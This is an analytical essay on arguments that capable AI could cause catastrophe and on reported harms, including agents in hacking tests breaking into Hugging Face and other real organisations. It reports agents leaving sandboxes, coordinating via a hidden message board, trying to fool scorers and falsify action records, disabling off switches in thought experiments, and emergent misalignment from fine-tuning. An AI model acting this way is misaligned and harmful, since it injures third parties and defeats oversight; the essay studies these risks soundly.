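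In the last case, the agent faces no penalty and would probably succeed. It leaves the switch alone only because people would switch it off at once if it failed, and a 40% chance of failing is too high. If it became capable enough to succeed more than about 84% of the time (0.8 / 0.95), it would disable the switch.

All of this is consistent with Omohundro, who argued in 2013 that designers should build cooperative goals into such systems and that society needs laws and enforcement for them as it does for people. Whether an agent has reason to resist being switched off depends on everything its goal includes, though his one-sentence version of the argument could mislead someone into thinking that every capable agent will resist.

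### Steps 12 to 15 of Anders's argument

The argument that Anders used in his classes to persuade students that general AI would soon cause human extinction ends with these steps, slightly reworded here:

12. For almost any goals that a general AI would have, pursuing them in a way that had an overwhelmingly large impact on the world would result in a catastrophe for humans.
13. Therefore, if somebody invents a general AI with almost any goals, there will be a catastrophe for humans.
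14. If humans will invent a general AI soon, and step 13 is true, there will be such a catastrophe soon.
15. Therefore, there will be such a catastrophe soon.

Anders drops the condition about impact between steps 12 and 13, so an earlier step has to show that a general AI would have an overwhelming impact. An earlier step also has to show that people will invent one soon.

Even if "almost any goals" would be catastrophic in a general AI, that indicates little about the goals developers will actually give it, because developers don't choose goals at random. Critics on LessWrong drew an analogy to books. Almost any string of characters is gibberish, but it doesn't follow that the next published book will be gibberish, because authors don't choose characters at random.

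The meaning of "most possible goals" is unclear. Suppose an agent could bring about five outcomes, and all but one require it to stay switched on. If somebody ranks the outcomes at random, one that requires the agent to stay on will come top 80% of the time. Roughly, instrumental goals seem to converge because an agent that is still running can do more things. But the 80% depends on how somebody divides up the outcomes. If "switched off" becomes four separate outcomes, depending on what the agent has finished first, the figure falls to 50%. One critic reasonably said that, because there are infinitely many possible goals, the fraction that would be dangerous has no meaning until somebody specifies how to count them.

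One defender of the argument replied that most programs crash when first written, and users don't see this because programmers test and fix them before release. He thought testing and fixing would be much harder with an AI that could modify itself. Another argued that developers wouldn't get the chance to fix the AI, since it would try to take over the world the first time they ran it. The critics answered that the first such machines would be stupid, and that by the time anyone built cleverer ones, there would be better ways to test them and trustworthy older machines to help control them.

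The critics have been closer to the truth about the first run so far. The time horizon of the best models grew from about four minutes to at least 16 hours over three years, and developers could test every model in between. But developers could still fail to notice that they had selected the wrong goal.

*Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) describes a case in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, the method behind the evolved antennas, to produce a circuit that generated a regular oscillating signal. The algorithm instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. The circuit had the output the researchers were selecting for, but it presumably wouldn't have worked in a room without computers. Training a large AI model carries a similar risk, because developers mostly reward behaviour instead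 of writing down a goal. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the rewards can't distinguish them. Researchers call it misalignment when a system pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend.

How much testing helps depends on how a misaligned system would behave during the tests. Suppose developers are 90% confident that their system has the goal they intended, and it then passes 100 safety tests. If a misaligned system would fail each test 5% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass them all only about 0.6% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the developers' confidence should then rise above 99.9%. But if a misaligned system would pass every test as reliably as a safe one, their confidence should stay at 90% however many tests they run.

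A misaligned system might well pass every test. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi. In some situations, promoting human welfare may be its best way to do that, and it will do so for as long as this remains true. A simpler case is the agent that leaves the switch alone because the chance of failing is too high. It behaves perfectly in every test until it is capable enough for an attempt to be worth the risk.

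Selection can fail unnoticed, so developers can choose carefully among systems and still end up with one that has a goal they would never have chosen. This isn't enough to establish step 13, because it doesn't show that selection usually fails unnoticed.

### Motives, and software that does what people mean

Alexander Kruel, a long-standing critic of arguments like Anders's, objected that being able to do harm doesn't give an AI a motive to do it. He asked why a general AI that could take over the world would do so rather than do nothing. It would have no evolved ambition or fear of death, he argued, and designers who ask it to improve a piece of software haven't asked it to turn the planet into computers.

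Kruel is right that a motive doesn't come automatically with intelligence. The orthogonality thesis supports him, because if intelligence can go with almost any goal, it doesn't make conquest a more likely one. But an agent with a goal doesn't need a separate motive for every harmful act. The agent in the shutdown example disables the switch because 0.95 is greater than 0.8, not because it fears death. People give AI agents goals because an agent that did nothing would be useless.

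His other main objection was that each generation of software has become better at doing what its users mean, so the record of narrow AI suggests that general AI will be safe. He also noted that when narrow AI fails, it usually damages its own performance. A self-driving car that can't handle a situation, for example, stops or crashes. He found it implausible that general AI would instead fail in the way people fear, by doing everything superbly except what its designers intended.

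One of his arguments for this was that something no better than people at preventing errors does not threaten humanity's survival. To build something better, he argued, designers would first have to become dramatically better at preventing errors themselves, and designers that good wouldn't make an error that destroys everyone.

This assumes that designers can only give a machine abilities they have themselves. AlphaZero is a counterexample, because its developers gave it the rules of chess and it became far better at the game than they were. Developers are also more likely to investigate a chess program that loses than one that plays well for a reason they didn't intend. As somebody pointed out in the LessWrong debates, companies routinely sell software with serious security holes because it works well enough to sell.

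In reply to the argument from the record of software, Rob Bensinger, another participant in these debates, said that understanding an intention is different from adopting it. Krakovna makes the same point with an example from evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive and have children, but someone who understands this can still eat a whole cake for pleasure. Similarly, a system could know exactly what its users meant and use that knowledge to pursue something else, as a con artist uses his understanding of what his victim wants.

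Bensinger's distinction refutes the argument that a general AI would be safe because it would understand people. It doesn't fully rebut Kruel's claim that software has become better at *doing* what people mean. General-purpose models are further evidence for that claim, since they can follow ordinary-language requests that no program could have followed in 2010. This should make people somewhat more confident that developers can get general AI to do what they want.

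How much more confident software's record should make us depends on why software improved. It improved largely because users complained when it did something they didn't want, and developers fixed it. That process works when people notice the problem in time and the system doesn't interfere with the repair. The record is therefore good evidence about ordinary faults but much weaker evidence about a system that behaves well only until it can disable its off switch. The trend also has exceptions. For example, some developers have reported misconduct by their own AI agents.

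Even if the trend continued until software did exactly what its users meant, general AI could still do harm, because some users intend harm. A system that perfectly understood and obeyed a thief would help him steal more effectively than one that often misunderstood him. The thief would supply the motive, so the system could do harm even though its ability doesn't give it a motive of its own.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

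In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection to the argument that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct this argument, which they call the standard argument, from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

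Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid, so they look for one meaning that makes both premises true.

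They doubt the second premise if both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons. Someone brought up to believe that counting grains of sand was the purpose of life could come to question it. A superintelligent system with human abilities and more should be able to do this too.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt the first. Go programs already play far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they know nothing about the world beyond the board. The Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) rejects Omohundro's argument on the assumption that he was describing the kind of AI that already existed. If he had been, a Go program would be a good counterexample, since it considers only board positions and can't consider robbing a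 bank.

Müller and Cannon argue that Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when it can look beyond the game and consider its power supply and its opponents. They ask why a system that can do this couldn't also consider whether chess is worth it. To them, it seems arbitrary to suppose that an improved Go program could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

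Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, all else being equal, is false for this agent.

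Someone could define "better" without mentioning the agent's goal, for instance as breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments. The agent could then agree that killing everyone would be worse by that standard and still have no reason to care. Häggström thinks the agent could also reflect on its final goal, but it would need a standard for comparing that goal with others, and its only standard is the goal itself. If an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible considered switching to protecting ecosystems, it would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has.

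He allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the agent changed its goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The agent would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips, not through the moral insight that Müller and Cannon were hoping for.

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three contested claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent that knows them must act on them. He is sceptical that they are, and concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. He also concedes that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute. Bostrom had suggested a different reply in 2012,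 that even if moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a position between the two sides. If a system's goals can change as it reflects, they might settle at one of a limited number of end points, more than the single one that an objective morality might dictate but fewer than the orthogonality thesis suggests. Developers would then have to work out which end points were good for people and start the system near one of them.

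Müller and Cannon are right that defining intelligence as the ability to reach goals doesn't settle how a mind with human-like abilities would treat its own goals. But the ability to reflect on goals doesn't guarantee a good result, since some people reflect on theirs and conclude that they should commit massacres. Reflection would protect people from general AI only if the system reflected, reached a benign conclusion and acted on it before it did any harm.

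Their objection also has little effect on the everyday argument, whose conclusion is only that general AI could do harm. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. Such a system would need to know about the world beyond the Go board, but it wouldn't need to be superintelligent or out of everyone's control.

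### Which version of premise 3 survives

As stated, premise 3 is that a system with general deductive power and a goal *could* work out harmful means to the goal. This follows almost directly from the definition of general deductive power, because a system that can work out which actions would reach a goal in any subject can work out harmful ones too. Kruel doubted that the system would use harmful means, and Müller and Cannon thought it might reconsider the goal, but neither objection implies that it couldn't work out such means.

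A stronger version of the argument is that a general AI would have a reason to use harmful means even if nobody meant any harm. As the shutdown example shows, this is true only when the harmful means improve the agent's chances of achieving its goal by enough to outweigh any penalty the goal places on them, and the agent is capable enough to use them successfully. Instrumental convergence gives some reason to expect such cases with many different goals, but how many there are depends on what developers put into the goals and whether training produces what they intended.

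The strongest version of the claim is that a general AI with almost any goal would cause a catastrophe. Anders needed this version for step 13. To establish it, he would have had to show that the goals developers select are about as dangerous as goals picked at random, and none of the arguments above shows that.

Premise 4, that nothing reliably prevents the system from using harmful means, is harder to judge by argument alone. The obvious safeguards are a penalty in the goal, an off switch and testing before release. As described above, a penalty can be too small for an important task, an agent may be able to disable the switch, and a misaligned system may pass its tests. But a safeguard that can fail might still work nearly every time. Finding out how often these safeguards fail requires evidence from systems that people have built and used.

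## The record of harm from narrow systems and general-purpose agents

Hospitals, armies and drug companies have used narrow AI for years, and since about 2025 AI companies have also let general-purpose agents act on real computers. Both kinds of system have caused harm, or at least near misses. The record for narrow AI is longer and mostly involves less capable systems.

### Machines too limited for the job

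Bundy, who predicted a wide variety of specialised programs, argues that any threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, not too smart. MYCIN's advice on cholera would have been an example of this kind of harm if a doctor had followed it.

A well-documented medical example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the program on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The program missed 67% of the 2,552 stays in which patients had sepsis. It also raised an alert on 18% of all stays, so only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis.

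The study didn't count how many patients were harmed, and doctors often recognise sepsis without help. But the absence of an alert gave doctors little reason to feel reassured, because about 5.4% of stays without an alert involved sepsis, compared with about 6.6% of all stays.

Bundy proposes giving each program a model of its own limits, so that it can warn users when a case falls outside them. This would have helped with cholera, but less with the sepsis program, which performed badly on the task its developers built it for.

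He expects limited machines to hurt individuals but not to threaten humanity, unless people are stupid enough to give one control of weapons of mass destruction. He was among the computer scientists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 American plan to shoot down Soviet missiles within seconds of launch, which would have left nobody time to check whether an alarm was real. Earlier warning systems had raised false alarms over a moonrise and a flock of geese, but fortunately a person could still call off any retaliation.

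### Dangerous systems that are not general

Bundy's examples are machines that do their jobs badly. Stuart Armstrong, a defender of the orthogonality thesis, imagined a narrow system that does its job extremely well. It designs medicines far better than any person, can do nothing else, and has the goal of reducing human mortality 50 years from now. If mortality means the number of deaths in that year, the system can reduce it by ensuring that few people are still alive by then. To pass trials, its drugs have to keep patients alive and make them healthier for a few years, so it could design one that helps at first and causes death or sterility later.

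Critics replied that a program with no understanding of human minds couldn't deceive anyone. Its operators could ask for a full explanation of each drug, see the problem and change the goal. Armstrong answered that the program wouldn't need to lie, because it might print the design with a forecast of lower mortality, and nobody would realise why mortality would fall. Others thought no sensible developer would choose this goal. If the goal were to lower the chance of death for people already alive, killing them would no longer help.

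The critics make a good point about the goal, and nobody has a program that can predict a drug's effects over decades. But the thought experiment works as an argument about what is possible. It requires a badly chosen goal and great skill at reaching it, and a narrow system can have both.

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that their AI model for drug discovery could propose toxic compounds instead of medicines. They made none of the compounds, and making a weapon would take much more than a list of predicted molecules. Still, someone who wanted to cause harm could have used the model, even though it had no harmful goal of its own.

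Harm therefore doesn't require general ability, and a list of harms from narrow systems is not by itself evidence about general AI. Unlike these narrow systems, a general system could work out harmful methods that nobody had set it up to look for. A drug-discovery model searches only for molecules, so its output would not include a plan to break into a computer.

### Training on one bad habit

General-purpose models can also go wrong more broadly than narrow ones. A bad rule about antibiotics would have made MYCIN prescribe the wrong ones, but it would not have caused errors outside medicine, because MYCIN did nothing else. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found that a small amount of bad training can affect a large language model's answers on almost any subject.

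Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used a second copy of GPT-4o to score how harmful each answer was and to filter out answers that made no sense.

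About 20% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The misaligned answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The rate rose to about 50% with the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

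| Training data | Effect on unrelated questions | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | 20% of answers misaligned | |
| Secure code | No similar effect | Whether any training on code would do it |
| Insecure code that the user had openly asked for, for example to teach a class | No similar effect | Whether the flawed code itself is to blame |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | No similar effect | Whether the model has merely lost its habit of refusing |

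In a post on the original 2025 experiments, Betley, Tan and colleagues report ten training runs with the insecure code and six with each of the other data sets, so a single odd run can't explain the difference.

The most informative comparison is with the code that the user had asked for, because it contained the same flaws but implied something different about the assistant's intent. It is helpful to give a class the flawed code it requested, but not to quietly give the same code to a user who trusts the assistant. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picked up the intent implied by the unrequested flaws and applied it elsewhere.

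Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. The same researchers trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences, using continuations from a model instructed to be evil. These contained many numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The tuned model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question's format resembled the training data. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports, with up to 40% of answers misaligned.

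Later work looked for the cause inside the models. Several groups found patterns of internal activity that accompany misaligned answers, including one that researchers labelled a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthens this pattern, which then also becomes active on questions unrelated to code. Suppressing such patterns reduces the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). The changes in internal activity on the training questions overlapped considerably with those on unrelated questions, as one would expect if the training had altered something that the model uses for both. The original model's internal activity on the unrelated questions also partly predicted how misaligned the tuned model's answers to them would be. Betley and colleagues still call the cause an open question.

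Developers can probably avoid the worst of this effect. In one follow-up study, it appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, so a few bad examples in a large data set would be unlikely to make a model recommend hiring a hitman. In the same study, a little further training on harmless examples noticeably reduced the effect.

The models in these experiments only answered questions, and Betley and colleagues say that their tests may not predict practical harm. The misbehaviour also had no single aim behind it, unlike that of the chess robot that resists being switched off. The experiments matter more for premise 4. Developers try to make a model behave well mainly through training, and here training on one task changed the models' behaviour on others in ways that surprised specialists.

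### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for download. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill by having an agent exploit a flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

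Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for other agents, and then a way to reach the internet.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

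METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. They therefore looked for ways to fool it, including by researching how to alter the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records that METR examined, agents had falsified something, though only on a small scale. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

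According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents opened no customer content except five data sets with apparent links to hacking tests. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said in November that the agents had stolen no critical data, as ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

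These models write out their reasoning before they act, so the investigators could read what many of the agents had considered. Some recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and continued anyway. One stopped, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as permission. Others refused, including one that called breaking into the servers "clearly unethical".

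METR's researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. Their totals are therefore approximate, and they may have missed some of the variety in the 700 agents' motives.

### Tests at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions in each of these runs said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

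The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target. In each run it eventually identified the system as real, but it never stopped for that reason. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data, which Anthropic considers the most serious damage.

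Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself otherwise, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the setting was staged.

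The last case involved an unreleased research model that scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own after it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic says cautiously that this would fit a pattern of newer models behaving better, but three cases with different circumstances can't establish a pattern.

Also in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test 122 times. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Scientific American, the actions included sending people malicious files and planting hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems.

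In the most serious case, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept its code, which the maintainer rejected. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm. It also says nobody can be sure how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

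Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation found further cases and that some attempts succeeded. The successes presumably came from that organisation's tests, since AISI's agents failed.

These figures can't be combined into a general rate of misbehaviour. The rate was about one in 23,500 at Anthropic (six of 141,006 runs) and about one in 12 at AISI (ten of 122). Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model might have been able to reach the internet, and in many of them it may not have been able to or needed to, whereas AISI deliberately gave its agents access. Both organisations had told the models to hack something, so neither rate is much evidence of how an agent would behave when asked to book a train.

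### Faulty tests or misaligned agents

Anthropic thinks its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models acted on the premise that they were in an exercise of a kind that amounts to an instruction to attack, and the people who set it up had made a mistake with the network. Anthropic also says that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the behaviour.

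Much of what happened at OpenAI fits this reading too. The company had set unsolvable tasks, left its usual safeguards off and missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board. In late June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided they didn't need to stop. After the attack, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. It also says that its existing monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been on for these tests.

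California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a harsher version of the same argument. He sued OpenAI in November 2026, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports his claim, untested in court, that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

But a faulty test explains how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face better than it explains why they did. OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit particular pieces of software, but nobody had asked them to attack another company. Anthropic's models had the excuse of a false belief, but many of OpenAI's agents had noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was real and out of bounds. Other agents from the same tests saw the same message board and refused to join in, so the environment didn't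 force the attack.

Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is probably true, and it is what we would expect from premise 3. The agents were trying to pass a test, and breaking into a company looked like a way to do that. So did collecting passwords that might be useful later, which is a fairly clear case of an instrumental goal. The example is less striking than Omohundro's chess robot robbing a bank, because hacking was already part of the task these agents were given.

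OpenAI has itself moved towards this explanation. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later understood that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. It also found a likely source in training. Attempts to cheat by looking for hidden files or probing the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and training rewarded some of them. This resembles the circuit that turned out to be a radio, because developers were again selecting for a result without knowing how the system was getting it.

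Anthropic's explanation serves its own interests. It is convincing for the research model that stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7, which recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever the model believed. This admission carries some weight, because blaming a misconfigured network would have been less embarrassing for a company that sells the models.

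The best explanation therefore has to include both the faulty tests and the misaligned behaviour. The agents would have stayed in their sandboxes if the tests had not been faulty, and most of the agents at OpenAI would have given up on the impossible tasks if their behaviour had not been misaligned.

For premise 4, the safeguards that were missing matter as much as the ones that failed. Their absence is encouraging in one way, because developers already have measures that would probably have prevented most of the damage. But someone has to turn them on, and even a hundredfold reduction in attacks would leave some. Suppose that one agent in 20 would attack an outside system without safeguards, and one in 2,000 would with them. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. With 20,000 agents, it would still expect ten attacks.

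IBTimes UK describes a later case from California's complaint. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly left its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but the run continued for two hours until people intervened.

### How serious the harm was

These agents broke into working companies, took passwords and private data, and published malicious software that ran on strangers' computers. A person who did the same would have committed a serious crime. The known harm still fell far short of a catastrophe. No report mentions an injury or a death, and the known losses were mostly data and the time people spent on investigations and repairs.

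There have probably been more cases than are known. Anthropic found its three by searching old records, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

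A catastrophe would require agents that kept going while people tried hard to stop them and that could do much greater damage, not just more incidents like these. Anthropic says that none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere or deliberately escape. At OpenAI, activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR's account gives no sign that they fought to continue. The agents also got in one another's way and spent days on a check that didn't exist.

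None of this is strong evidence that a more capable system would be safe. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and causing a catastrophe wouldn't have helped. They also faced human opposition for only part of the time, because OpenAI didn't notice the activity that led it to discover the attack until 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. People who think future systems could escape human control would have expected something like the events of July, as would people who think developers will fix such problems as they appear, so the attack shouldn't much change either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. It is much stronger evidence that agents will use harmful means nobody asked for, because a sceptic like Kruel would have thought it very unlikely that 700 agents would attack a company over a test score.
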